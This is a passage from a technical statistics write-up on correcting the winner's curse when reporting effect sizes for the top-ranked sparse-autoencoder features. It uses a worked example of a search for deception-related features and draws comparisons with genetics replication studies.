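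where s(i) is whichever candidate takes rank i. They simulated 1,000 independent estimates with true effects of zero and computed ordinary 90 per cent intervals. Averaged over all 1,000, coverage was 90 per cent, as it should be. But for the 65 most extreme estimates it was close to zero, and for estimates nearer the middle it was close to 100 per cent. Two later methods that control the FCR showed a milder version of the same pattern, with too little coverage at the top ranks and too much lower down.

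Their simulation did not include Benjamini and Yekutieli's own intervals, but the worked example allows a direct calculation. Suppose that all 4.26 million true effects are zero, the errors are independent, and the team reports the 20 features with the largest absolute d. An interval then misses whenever its estimate lies more than 5.17 standard errors from zero. The number of such estimates follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 almost exactly, which gives:

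| Rank | Chance that the FCR interval misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 to 20 | under 0.5% each |

These chances add up to 1, so the FCR is 1/20, or the nominal 5 per cent. Yet the interval for the top-ranked feature misses nearly two times in three. Bonferroni intervals avoid this because they cover all ranks at once at least 95 per cent of the time, so the interval at any one rank misses at most 5 per cent of the time.

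The interval for the team's winner, 0.28 to 1.32, is less likely to overstate the effect than the table suggests. It would do so only if a feature with a true d below 0.28 reached 0.80 by luck, which takes an error of at least 5.2 standard errors. That is realistic only if a large part of the pool has true effects just below 0.28. The under-coverage is a much greater concern for a study whose best feature has a d of around 0.5, because noise alone could have produced that value.

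Intervals with 95 per cent coverage at every rank also keep the FCR at 5 per cent for any top-R list, because the FCR is then the average of the miss rates at each rank. They also need no recomputing when someone shortens the list. By contrast, if a team publishes FCR intervals for 20 features and another group follows up only the top five, the guarantee no longer holds for those five unless someone recomputes the intervals. In the worked example, recomputing would increase the half-width only from 0.52 to 0.54, so skipping it would do little harm.

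Morrison and Simon build such intervals with a bootstrap. The simplest version draws a new value for each candidate from a normal distribution centred on its estimate, ranks the new values, and records how far the value at each rank lies above the estimate that generated it. After many repetitions, the distribution of these differences at rank 1 approximates the distribution of the winner's error. Subtracting its upper and lower quantiles from the winner's original estimate gives the interval. Because the errors at the top are mostly positive, the interval shifts downwards and can lie entirely below the estimate.

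In most of the simulations, the bootstrap intervals had close to the intended coverage and were shorter than the intervals from the FCR methods. But the coverage is approximate, since the method treats noisy estimates as the true effects. Coverage fell below the intended level for a small set of parameters when most true effects were zero and a few were not, roughly the mix one would expect in a search for deception features. A stricter version resamples the prompts and repeats the whole search each time, which preserves the correlations between features but takes hundreds of searches.

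Rank conditional coverage is an average over all the features that might have taken a given rank, so a team with a prior interest in one feature cannot use it to claim 95 per cent coverage for that feature. Claiming that requires the stronger, conditional kind of guarantee.

### The zoom correction

Bonferroni makes the same allowance for every candidate, including those with no realistic chance of ranking first. Zrnic and Fithian designed the zoom correction to concentrate on the serious contenders. It still starts from a region that contains all m true effects with 95 per cent probability, but it shapes that region to be narrow near the top:

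1. Take any hypothetical list of true effects θ₁, …, θ_m, and let Δ_j be the gap between the largest effect on the list and θ_j. The acceptance region consists of all possible results in which every estimate X_j lies within max(r, Δ_j/2) of θ_j. Candidates far behind the leader have such wide limits that they almost never fall outside them, and so they use up almost none of the 5 per cent error allowance.
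2. Choose r as small as possible while keeping the probability of a result outside the region at or below α. This value is the active radius. If all the true effects are equal, it is the half-width of a fully simultaneous interval. If one candidate is far ahead of the rest, it shrinks to the ordinary 1.96 standard errors.
3. Keep every hypothetical list whose acceptance region contains the results that the team observed.
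4. Collect the values that the surviving lists give for the winner's true effect. This step is the projection, and the smallest and largest of those values are the ends of the interval.

Nobody can check every list of 4.26 million effects. Zrnic and Fithian found that, for each trial value t of the winner's effect, it is enough to check one. In this worst-case vector the winner has effect t and every other candidate has

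θ_j = min{ (2X_j + t)/3, t }

The formula sets each rival's effect θ_j as close to t as its estimate X_j allows. At the limit, X_j lies on the lower edge of its range, where θ_j − X_j = (t − θ_j)/2, so θ_j = (2X_j + t)/3. Close rivals make the active radius as large as possible, so if t fails for this worst-case vector, it fails for every other vector with the same t. The interval therefore contains t exactly when |X_w − t| is no larger than the active radius for this vector.

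To cover the top k features, the method measures each gap from the k-th largest effect instead of the largest. A similar search over a single number then gives one half-width for all k intervals. With 95 per cent probability, all k intervals contain their true effects.

### Why zooming does not help in the worked example

Zrnic and Fithian use the union bound that underlies Bonferroni to show that the lower end of the zoom interval is identical to Bonferroni's unless some candidate's estimate lies more than four Bonferroni half-widths below the winner's. The upper end is identical unless some candidate's estimate lies more than two half-widths below.

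For the lower end of the interval, the correction drops only candidates that are more than four half-widths behind the winner, which is 22.8 standard errors in the worked example. The winner's estimate is at 8 standard errors and the lowest of 4.26 million noise estimates is typically near −5.1, so the largest gap is about 13. No candidate is dropped, and the lower end stays at exactly 0.23. For the upper end, the limit is 11.4 standard errors, and only about 1,400 candidates are further behind than that. Dropping so few has no visible effect, so the upper end stays at 1.37. For the top 20, the correction measures gaps from the estimate in twentieth place, so the gaps are smaller and it can drop even fewer candidates.

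Zrnic and Fithian also use the method to list the candidates that might have the largest true effect, by keeping every estimate within two half-widths of the winner's. This allows for the possibility that the winner was lucky and another candidate was unlucky. With millions of candidates, each half-width is nearly six standard errors. The winner here is eight standard errors above zero, so the list includes every estimate above −0.34, or 99.97 per cent of the pool. The team can be confident that its feature has an effect, but it cannot conclude from this method that the feature is better than one with an estimate of zero.

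Increasing the sample to about 1,600 prompts per class would put a d of 0.80 at 22.8 standard errors from zero, and the zoom correction would start to exclude most of the null candidates. With 5,500 per class, as in the refusal study *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the same d would be about 42 standard errors from zero. If ten features, including the winner, were then within 0.2 of the top and all others were far below, the correction would allow for only those ten and cut the half-width from about 0.11 to about 0.05. The relative gain is large, but Bonferroni's interval would already be narrow enough for most purposes.

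Zrnic and Fithian's examples have few candidates and a lot of data. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers, Bonferroni left nine models that might have the highest true win rate, while the zoom correction left six. For the Bradley–Terry score, another measure of strength, the counts were two and one. A team choosing among 26 layers or a few dozen probes is in a similar position and could expect a similar gain, as long as it did not also search for features on the same prompts.

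### What interpretability studies report

When interpretability researchers correct for multiple comparisons, they usually do so to decide whether an effect exists. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features associated with failure in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61. For each of the 24,576 features of an SAE on layer 8, the researchers computed Cohen's d between failed and successful prompts, and a p-value.

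Moghadasi and Ghaderi corrected the p-values with Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni that also limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 per cent. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that fails. They preferred it to Benjamini–Hochberg because they planned to interpret each significant feature by hand. 146 features passed, and 105 had an absolute d above 0.8. The top feature had a d of 2.93, for which they report a corrected p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ but no interval.

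The p-value rules out chance as the explanation for the association, but it doesn't correct the effect size of 2.93. The textbook standard error for these class sizes is about 0.19, and the Bonferroni multiplier for 24,576 candidates is 4.75, so a simultaneous interval would run from roughly 2.0 to 3.8. This interval is only a rough guide, because the textbook formula assumes normal data and the top feature is inactive on most prompts.

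The feature's first-place rank was also unstable. The top ten values of d lay between 2.66 and 2.93. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the analysis on five sets of prompts generated from different random seeds, this feature came first in only one. The features that came first in the other four were all among the original top five.

They found a more basic problem in the prompts, which was that the feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those. Switching the feature off did not restore accuracy, which fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. Without the "keys" prompts, only five features passed Holm's test, and the largest d was about 1.40. The effect of the word was real and appeared under every seed, but the d of 2.93 reflected the researchers' mix of prompts more than anything general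 about failure.

Using a corrected test as a filter inflates the estimates that only just pass, as the UK Biobank data showed for genetic variants. In the worked example, a feature passes a Bonferroni test if its estimated d exceeds 0.57. A feature with a true d of 0.40 passes only about 4 per cent of the time, and its estimate then averages 0.61. The positive result is correct, since the feature does have an effect, but the reported size is about 50 per cent too large. A Bonferroni interval around 0.61 would run from 0.04 to 1.18 and contain the true value.

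Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, applied Bonferroni to layers instead of features. They trained probes to detect questions that a model cannot answer from the information given, and chose the best layers from sweeps over as many as 65. To check that this selection had not created their results, they tested the weakest AUC among their main findings, 0.686 on 423 conversations, and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. This is far below the Bonferroni threshold for 49 layers, about 10⁻³, so the probe does better than chance even after correcting for the choice of layer.

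This test also leaves the effect size uncorrected. The reported numbers imply a standard error of about 0.026, and an interval that allows for 49 layers would run from about 0.60 to 0.77. Kamiński and colleagues give more direct evidence on size for another result, from probes trained on dialogues. The AUC of these probes lay between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the initial embedding in four models, so choosing the best layer can have added at most about 0.05. For some comparisons, they also label the best-layer score an optimistic upper bound.

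Other studies use separate data for selection and evaluation. Guo and colleagues select features with Benjamini–Hochberg on 7,063 prompts and use 1,755 others to measure the effects of intervening on those features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* selects the 150 highest-ranked features from each SAE on one split and evaluates them on another. It does not count the fact that all 150 clear the selection threshold as a finding, since the ranking guarantees this.

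*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* is closer to this section's approach because it corrects on the same data. It uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that mimic their correlations but carry no extra information about the label, and keeps a feature only if the original clearly outperforms its copy. About a quarter of the highly active features in one layer passed this test. The method limits the share of false features among those kept, but it doesn't adjust the effect sizes.

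A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study of SAE features or safety-relevant features that reports selection-adjusted intervals, though a wider search might find one. A Bonferroni interval takes little computation, and any study that reports a standard error and the number of candidates already includes the numbers needed to calculate one.

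## Intervals that condition on which feature won

A Bonferroni interval for the winning feature contains its true effect size in at least 95 per cent of searches, averaged over all the features that could win. But a paper usually claims that one particular feature separates deceptive from honest text with a certain d. Some statisticians argue that this narrower claim needs an interval that contains the true value in 95 per cent of the searches that select that feature.

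### Two guarantees for two questions

The two kinds of coverage are

marginal: P(interval contains θ_w) ≥ 0.95

conditional: P(interval contains θ_w, given w = j) ≥ 0.95 for every candidate j that could win

The conditional guarantee implies the marginal one, because overall coverage is an average of the coverages for each possible winner. The reverse is not true. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a true effect of four standard errors among rivals with no effect, and computed a 90 per cent Bonferroni interval for the effect of whichever candidate won. The intervals contained the winner's true effect 98 per cent of the time overall, and always when the real effect won, but only 81 per cent of the time when a rival won. A researcher who picked the wrong candidate was therefore also more likely to overstate its effect.

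The same happens in the worked example if one deception feature has a true d of 0.74 and all other candidates are noise. A noise feature wins only about 1 per cent of searches, but in those searches the 95 per cent Bonferroni interval misses the winner's true d about 12 per cent of the time.

In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) base the choice between a conditional and a marginal guarantee on the question being asked. If we ask how well drug A works because it won the trial, we need a conditional guarantee. A marginal one may be enough if we ask whether the winning treatment, whichever it is, has become more effective. In a feature search, asking how well a specific winning feature detects deception therefore calls for a conditional guarantee, while a marginal one may be enough for comparing two SAEs by the strength of their best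 features.

There are good reasons to settle for the marginal guarantee. A conditional interval must keep its coverage even for search outcomes that almost never occur, which makes it wider in ordinary searches. Neufeld and colleagues, who favour conditional coverage, concede that requiring it can remove nearly all power. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), an earlier paper by Zrnic and Fithian, cites a proof by Goeman and Solari that for every conditional method some simultaneous method is at least as powerful. Conditional coverage is still the better match for a claim about a named safety feature, but the simplest way to get it from the search data produces very wide intervals.

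### The truncated normal interval

Let l be the runner-up's estimate. Before the search, the estimate X_w for candidate w follows a normal curve centred on θ_w. Once w has won and the runner-up has scored l, X_w can only lie above l. If the errors are independent, the other estimates say nothing more about w's error. The distribution of X_w is then the same normal curve, cut off below l and rescaled so that its total area is 1. Statisticians call this a truncated normal distribution, and it gives

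P(X_w > x, given that w won and the runner-up scored l) = [1 − Φ((x − θ_w)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((l − θ_w)/σ)]

To get the 95 per cent interval, the team substitutes the observed estimate for x and keeps every value of θ_w for which this probability lies between 0.025 and 0.975.

In the worked example, the winner has d = 0.80 (8.0 standard errors) and the runner-up has d = 0.78 (7.8 standard errors). The probability is 0.025 at θ_w = −1.05 and 0.975 at θ_w = 0.95, so the interval runs from −1.05 to 0.95. The probability is 0.5 at θ_w = 0.47, which is the median-unbiased estimate, one that is as likely to be too high as too low.

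This interval includes zero and large negative effects, even though the chance that noise alone would produce a d of 0.80 anywhere in the pool was about three in a billion. Every winner of this search had to exceed 0.78, so conditioning on the win leaves only the margin of 0.02 as evidence. A feature with no effect would almost never reach 0.78, but if it did, it would also reach 0.80 about one time in five.

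The p-values lead to the same conclusion. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that the conditional test is significant only if the smallest p-value is below α times the next smallest. Here the one-sided p-values are about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both are tiny, but their ratio is 0.20, so the winner's effect is not significant under this test at α = 0.05.

### Close competitors and infinite expected length

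The result depends almost entirely on how far behind the runner-up is:

| Runner-up's d | Conditional interval for a winner with d = 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0.78 | −1.05 to 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 to 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 to 1.00 |

In the last row, the correction has vanished, and the interval is the ordinary one for a feature chosen in advance. Unfortunately, the top estimates in a large search tend to be close together. The two largest of 4.26 million pure-noise estimates differ by about 0.02 on average. The top ten features in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's search were similarly close.

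When the gap is small, the lower end of the interval is roughly

l − 3.7 σ² / (X_w − l)

so halving the gap about doubles the distance from l to the lower end. If the runner-up had scored 0.79, the interval would have started near −2.9. Gaps very close to zero are common enough to make the average length infinite. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved this for any normal estimate that selection cuts off on one side only. They add that such an interval can still be short most of the time. But its length has a very heavy tail, and the 99.9th percentile is about ten times the 99th.

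Their theorem also implies that ranking features by the absolute size of the difference, as many studies do, can help a great deal. A feature can then win by being far above or far below zero, so the allowed region extends to infinity in both directions and the interval's length has a limit, here 1.95. If the team had ranked by absolute d and found the same top two, the interval would run from −0.01 to 0.95. A feature with a strongly negative true effect would have won with a negative estimate, so an estimate of +0.80 makes such effects implausible. This works only if the team conditions on which feature won but not on the sign of its d.

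The polyhedral lemma, which Lee and colleagues published in 2016 for the lasso, a regression method that also selects variables, generalizes this method. It applies whenever a set of linear inequalities describes the selection. "Feature w came first" can be written this way, with one inequality X_j ≤ X_w for each other feature j. If the errors are normal with known covariance, the lemma gives the points at which to cut off the winner's distribution, even when the errors are correlated. It also covers selecting the top k features, where the cut-off for independent errors is the largest estimate among the features that were not selected.

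The assumption of normal errors is already a weakness of Bonferroni intervals. It matters even more here, because the interval's lower end, −1.05, depends on the shape of the normal curve more than 18 standard errors from its centre.

### The hybrid method

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed a hybrid method for researchers who need validity only on average over possible winners. It first builds simultaneous intervals for all candidates, using a small part of the 5 per cent error allowance. It then computes an interval for the winner, conditional on which candidate won and on the winner's simultaneous interval containing its true effect. The final interval can never extend beyond the simultaneous one, which limits its length.

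If the team uses a tenth of its error allowance on the first step, the simultaneous interval runs from 0.19 to 1.41 and the hybrid interval from 0.19 to 0.95. The hybrid interval is much narrower than the interval from −1.05 to 0.95, but about as wide as the Bonferroni interval with the shortened upper end, which ran from 0.23 to 1.00.

*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that hybrid intervals also give up the stronger guarantee of conditional coverage and have only unconditional coverage. Zrnic and Fithian add that because the first step uses part of the allowance, the method never quite returns to the ordinary interval, even when the winner is far ahead.

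### Adding noise before choosing

The conditional interval is so wide because selecting the winner uses nearly all the information in its estimate. A team can save some of that information for the interval by selecting the winner from a slightly noisy copy of the estimates.

Data thinning creates two independent versions of every estimate. In its simplest form, the team draws W_j for each candidate from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard error σ as the estimate X_j. It selects the candidate w with the largest X_j + W_j and measures that candidate by X_w − W_w. The two versions are independent because the shared error from X_j and the opposite errors from W_j cancel in their covariance. An ordinary interval around X_w − W_w therefore keeps its coverage conditional on w having been selected.

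Each copy has a standard error of 0.14, the same as if the team had split its prompts in half, so the real feature again has only about a 54 per cent chance of ranking first. Unlike splitting, thinning can be done without the prompts, using only the estimates and their standard errors. But if the features' errors are correlated, the added noise must have the same correlations.

Splitting and thinning both discard the information that the selection step did not need, and data carving recovers it. In the original version of carving, the team selects a feature using some of the prompts, then uses all of them to measure the winning feature's effect, conditioning on the selection. Neufeld and colleagues report that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting, although ready-made software is scarce.

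The same idea works with added noise. Suppose the team ranks the candidates by X_j + W_j, where the noise has standard deviation γ, and l is now the best noisy score among the losers. Given the selection, the density of the winner's original estimate is proportional to

φ((x − θ_w)/σ) · Φ((x − l)/γ)

The second factor is the probability that a feature with estimate x would have won. It replaces the sharp cut-off at l with a gradual one, so an estimate just above l is no longer a sign that the feature barely qualified.

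Suppose γ is 0.05 (half a standard error), the deception feature still wins, and the best noisy score among the other features is again 0.78. The 95 per cent interval then runs from 0.30 to 0.95. It is a third as long as the truncated normal interval, has the same conditional guarantee, and has a higher lower end than Bonferroni's. But the added noise makes the search as imprecise as one with 160 prompts per class instead of 200, so a real feature with d = 0.74 would rank first about 93 per cent of the time instead of 99.

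### Choosing the top k by an exponential mechanism

Bakshi and colleagues replace the added noise with a random choice whose probabilities they can write down. Each possible set E of k candidates gets a score s_E, for example the sum of its estimates, and the method picks one set with probability

P(E is chosen) = exp( s_E / (τ σ_s) ) / Σ exp( s_E′ / (τ σ_s) )

The sum runs over all sets E′ of size k, and σ_s is the standard deviation of their scores. The temperature τ controls the randomness. As τ approaches zero, the method almost always picks the top k.

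To set the temperature, the researcher chooses a regret budget q. Regret here is the best available score minus the score of the chosen set, divided by σ_s. Setting

τ = q / ln(number of possible sets)

keeps the average regret at or below q for any data. The inference then works as in the carving example: the normal density for a winner's estimate is multiplied by the probability of choosing that set. Because this probability comes straight from the formula, nobody has to work out cut-off points for each new scoring rule. Summing over all sets also sounds harder than it is, since a recursion computes the sum in about p × k steps for p candidates.

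The first simulation had 20 independent candidates, from which each method selected three. One candidate was a decoy with no true effect but a much noisier estimate than most others, so it was often selected by chance. In the runs that selected the decoy, the new method, data splitting and the polyhedral method all covered its true effect at the intended rate, but the zoom correction, which has only a marginal guarantee, did not. The polyhedral intervals were 496 per cent longer than the new method's. Data splitting gave intervals closer in length to the new method's but chose considerably worse candidates, whereas the new method chose almost as well as a plain top-three rule. In eight further comparisons, the polyhedral intervals were between 19 and 453 per cent longer than the new method's.

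These simulations had only 10 or 20 candidates, and the asymptotic theory keeps that number fixed while the sample grows. A search through millions of features is different, as the worked example shows. With k = 1 and q = 1, the value used in the simulations, the logarithm of 4.26 million lowers the temperature to 0.066. If nearly all candidates are noise, σ_s is about 0.1, and a feature at 0.80 is 21 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.78. This selection is so close to a plain ranking that the interval still runs from about −0.40 to 0.95.

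A budget of q = 5 would raise the lower end to about 0.38. The team would then choose the runner-up about a third of the time, but the runner-up's estimate is only 0.02 lower. If all the other candidates were noise, the average loss would be about 0.01, far below the budget's formal limit of 0.5. The default budget therefore looks too cautious for large searches.

### Randomised p-values

Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, published in November, need only the p-values. For each p, their procedure draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and flips a coin that lands heads with probability ε. It then creates two new p-values:

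heads: p⁽¹⁾ = p^ε and p⁽²⁾ = p^(1−ε) · U

tails: p⁽¹⁾ = p^ε · U and p⁽²⁾ = p^(1−ε)

If the candidate has no effect and p is uniform, the two are independent and each is a valid p-value. The researcher can select on p⁽¹⁾ and test on p⁽²⁾. A carved version goes back to the original p after selection and declares an effect if

p_w ≤ max{ α · (smallest p⁽¹⁾ among the losers), α^(1/(1−ε)) }

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.9, the second threshold is about 10⁻¹³. The deception feature's p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ is well below this, so the feature passes if it still ranks first on p⁽¹⁾, which noise would almost never prevent. Without randomisation, the feature failed because its runner-up was too close.

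Perry and Witten tested the method on 5,021,046 p-values for associations between genetic variants and type 2 diabetes, a pool about as large as the one in the worked example. They selected variants by a threshold instead of taking a single winner. When they conditioned without randomisation, they selected 1,816 variants and confirmed 1,347 of them. With carved p-values, they selected 1,909 variants, including all of the earlier selections, and confirmed 1,816 of the 1,909. They also compared the effect estimates with validation data created by thinning, and the mean squared error fell from 6.26 to 2.93.

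For effect sizes, the researcher also needs to know how the p-value's distribution depends on the true effect. This relationship is simple for a z-test, so the carved version then gives conditional intervals as well as tests. For a single winner, these results assume the candidates' p-values are independent. Extending them to dependent p-values generally requires the true effects of the other candidates, which the researcher does not know.

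### What a probing study would have to change

A team that wants to report a conditional interval has to fix its selection rule before looking at the results. The rule must specify which layers, concepts and token rules are compared, whether features are ranked by d or its absolute value, and how many will be reported. Informal steps, such as Shi and colleagues' use of GPT-4o to rate their top features, invalidate the calculation. A team could avoid this by having the features rated first and ranking only those that pass, as long as the ratings do not use the labelled prompts used to estimate the effect sizes.

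For the randomised methods, the team also has to include the noise when it ranks the features. It should choose the noise level or regret budget in advance, draw the random numbers once, and report the feature that wins, even if another has a higher original estimate. Redrawing until a preferred feature wins is another round of selection. Two teams with the same data may report different features, which some researchers will dislike, though when the estimates are close, the data are not enough to distinguish those features anyway.

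The team must also commit to one kind of interval in advance. If it uses the conditional interval when the winner is far ahead and Bonferroni when the top features are close, neither method's coverage guarantee holds for the combined procedure. The randomised methods cannot be applied to studies that have already ranked their features without added noise. These studies can still use the truncated normal or hybrid interval if their selection rule was explicit, or measure the chosen feature on fresh prompts, which provides conditional coverage whatever the rule was.

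## Shrinking the estimates with a model of all the effects

The conditional interval for the deception feature uses only its own estimate and the runner-up's, but the other four million candidates show how large true effects usually are. If most features in the pool separate deceptive from honest text weakly or not at all, an estimate of 0.80 is more likely to come from a smaller true effect and good luck than from a larger one and bad luck. Empirical Bayes methods correct for this by estimating the distribution of true effects from the whole pool. They use that distribution as a prior (which effects to expect before looking at a particular feature) and pull each estimate towards it, which statisticians call shrinkage.

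### Normal shrinkage

Suppose the true effects θ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and each estimate X adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. The estimates then have variance τ² + σ², of which only τ² reflects real differences between features. The covariance of θ and X is also τ², so the best prediction of θ from X is a line through zero with slope τ²/(τ² + σ²):

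E[θ | X] = X · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is the mean of the posterior, the distribution of θ once the estimate is known. Its variance is τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

In the worked example, σ is 0.1. If τ is 0.3, the slope is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, and the deception feature's estimate shrinks from 0.80 to 0.72. The 95 per cent posterior interval runs from 0.53 to 0.91, compared with 0.23 to 1.37 for Bonferroni. The posterior interval is narrower because it uses the prior, so its accuracy depends on how accurate the prior is.

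Shrinkage introduces bias when the true effect is held fixed. Over repeated samples, a feature with a true d of 0.74 would get a shrunken estimate of 0.67 on average, while its naive estimate would average 0.74. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, show that the comparison reverses when the estimate is held fixed instead. Among all features whose naive estimate is 0.80, the true effects average 0.72, so the naive estimate is the biased one. Van Zwet and Cator also prove that, if the prior is correct, the naive estimate overstates the size of an effect by more and more as the selection threshold rises, while the bias of the shrunken estimate vanishes.

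### Allowing for features with no effect

A single normal curve is a poor prior for a feature search. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the candidates are null, with a true d of zero, and the other 0.1 per cent have effects with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the true effects across the whole pool is then only 0.001 × 0.09 = 0.00009. A team that fitted one normal prior would therefore multiply every estimate by about 0.009 and report the deception feature's d as 0.007.

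The usual solution is a mixture prior. A share π₀ of the candidates is null and the rest follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. For a feature with estimate x, the probability that it is null is

P₀(x) = π₀ N(x; 0, σ²) / [ π₀ N(x; 0, σ²) + (1 − π₀) N(x; 0, σ² + τ²) ]

where N(x; 0, v) is the height at x of a normal curve with mean zero and variance v. The posterior mean combines this probability with the shrinkage that a real effect would receive:

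E[θ | x] = [1 − P₀(x)] · x · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With π₀ = 0.999 and τ = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Naive d | Probability that the feature is null | Estimate if it is real | Shrunken d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 98% | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 | 26% | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 4% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | about 1 in a billion | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The correction is mild for the top-ranked feature and severe for features a little further down the list. An estimate of 0.45 falls to 0.30 mainly because the feature may have no effect at all. The true d is probably either zero or near 0.4, and 0.30 is the average over those two possibilities. A report should therefore also give the 26 per cent probability that the effect is zero, because an interval around 0.30 would not show the two possibilities.

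### Tweedie's formula

The team can also shrink its estimates without choosing a shape for the prior. Let g be the unknown distribution of true effects. The distribution of the estimates, called the marginal density, is then

m(x) = ∫ N(x; θ, σ²) g(θ) dθ

Differentiating the normal curve with respect to x multiplies it by (θ − x)/σ². The slope of the marginal density is therefore

m′(x) = m(x) · ( E[θ | x] − x ) / σ²

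and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

E[θ | x] = x + σ² · d/dx log m(x)

The prior no longer appears, so the team needs only the density of its estimates, which it can observe. Above zero, the density usually falls as x increases, so the correction is downward. Under the mixture prior, the slope of log m is −8 at 0.80, which gives 0.80 − 0.01 × 8 = 0.72. At 0.45, the slope is about −15, and the result is again 0.30.

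Herbert Robbins first reported the formula in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, developed it as a correction for the largest of many estimates. Geneticists have adopted it too. Forde and colleagues describe a version that divides the range of the test statistics into bins of equal width and uses the bins to estimate the log density. They contrast it with methods that condition on significance, which correct each variant without using information from the others.

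This correction is least reliable for the largest estimates. The histogram of 4.26 million estimates determines the slope near zero very precisely, but the team has only two estimates around 0.80 and none above it, so the slope there depends almost entirely on the curve the team chose to fit. A mixture prior has the same problem because it relies on an assumed normal tail where data are missing. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, point out that Efron's estimator assumes independent estimates, and they propose a bootstrap for correlated ones.

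### Does the prior fit the search?

The figures of 0.1 per cent and 0.3 were assumptions, and the team's results contradict them. If they were correct, a pool of 4.26 million candidates would contain about 4,260 real effects. About 24 of these would have estimates above 0.80, and the largest estimate would be near 1.15, but the team's largest estimate was 0.80.

At least two other priors would fit that maximum. If real effects are as common as assumed but smaller, with τ = 0.2, the expected maximum is about 0.81. The winner shrinks to 0.64 and an estimate of 0.45 shrinks to 0.21. If τ is 0.3 but only one candidate in 40,000 is real, the expected maximum is about 0.80. The winner still shrinks to 0.72, but a candidate with an estimate of 0.45 is now 93 per cent likely to be null, and its estimate shrinks to 0.03.

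The rest of the list can help decide between the two priors. The prior with many small effects predicts about 16 estimates above 0.60, and the prior with few large effects predicts about three. Fitting π₀ and τ by maximum likelihood makes this comparison over the whole range of estimates. A team should still simulate a complete search from its fitted prior and compare the top of the simulated list with the top of its real one. This takes minutes and would have immediately exposed the problem with the original assumptions.

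### What happened when geneticists replicated their findings

Replication studies in genetics offer the best test of these methods. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011) proved in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies* that no estimator can be unbiased for every possible true effect once results have been selected by a significance threshold. They therefore aimed to reduce bias and variance rather than eliminate bias. They used a "spike-and-slab" prior, which assigns some probability to the effect being zero (the spike) and spreads the rest evenly over a range of positive effects (the slab).

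They chose the prior by judgement, whereas empirical Bayes would fit it to all the variants tested. They used a sceptical prior, under which most discoveries would be false, and a confident one, under which most would be real. Their preferred estimate averaged the two, weighting each by how well it fitted the data.

They applied it to nine variants from the psoriasis study that Zhou and Wright also examined. From the effects they list, on the scale of log odds ratios, one can calculate how close each method came to the follow-up results:

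| Estimate | Average effect | Average distance from follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.437 | 0.126 |
| Conditional on significance | 0.349 | 0.052 |
| Bayesian, averaged over both priors | 0.320 | 0.056 |
| Bayesian, sceptical prior only | 0.169 | 0.162 |
| Follow-up | 0.311 | – |

The averaged Bayesian estimate removed nearly all of the overall inflation, but for individual variants it was no more accurate than an older correction that conditions on significance and needs no prior. The sceptical prior did worse than making no correction. For one variant it gave an effect of 0.049, while the confident prior gave 0.468 and the follow-up study found 0.464. Nine variants are too few to rank the averaged estimate against the older correction, but they are enough to show that a badly chosen prior can make estimates much less accurate.

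In simulations, the Bayesian method had a clearer advantage when studies had low statistical power. When the true effect was 0.095 and a study had a 10 per cent chance of reaching significance at the 5 per cent level, the Bayesian method's typical error was 0.148, compared with 0.273 for the conditional method.

Follow-up estimates are also an imperfect benchmark. In a study of type 1 diabetes, three of four variants had larger effects on follow-up than the averaged Bayesian correction predicted. Xu and colleagues point out that the follow-up study reported only the variants that replicated successfully, so its estimates were also selected. The fourth variant's effect fell from 0.315 to 0.148, although its original p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ was so small that any method would have corrected the estimate very little. The drop is more likely due to differences between the two groups of people than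 to luck.

A later study, *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery* (Alipanahi, Hormozdiari and colleagues, 2020), fitted the mixture prior to the full set of variants, as one would in a feature search. It looked for variants associated with the shape of the optic nerve head in 65,680 people. The fit gave π₀ = 0.958 and τ² = 0.000427, so about 4 per cent of variants had an effect, and those effects had a standard deviation of 0.021. The researchers shrank their estimates with the formula above, took the 214 significant variants that also appeared in an earlier study, and regressed the earlier study's effects on the shrunken ones. The slope would have been below one if shrinkage had left the estimates too high, but it was 0.983, within one standard error (0.041) of one.

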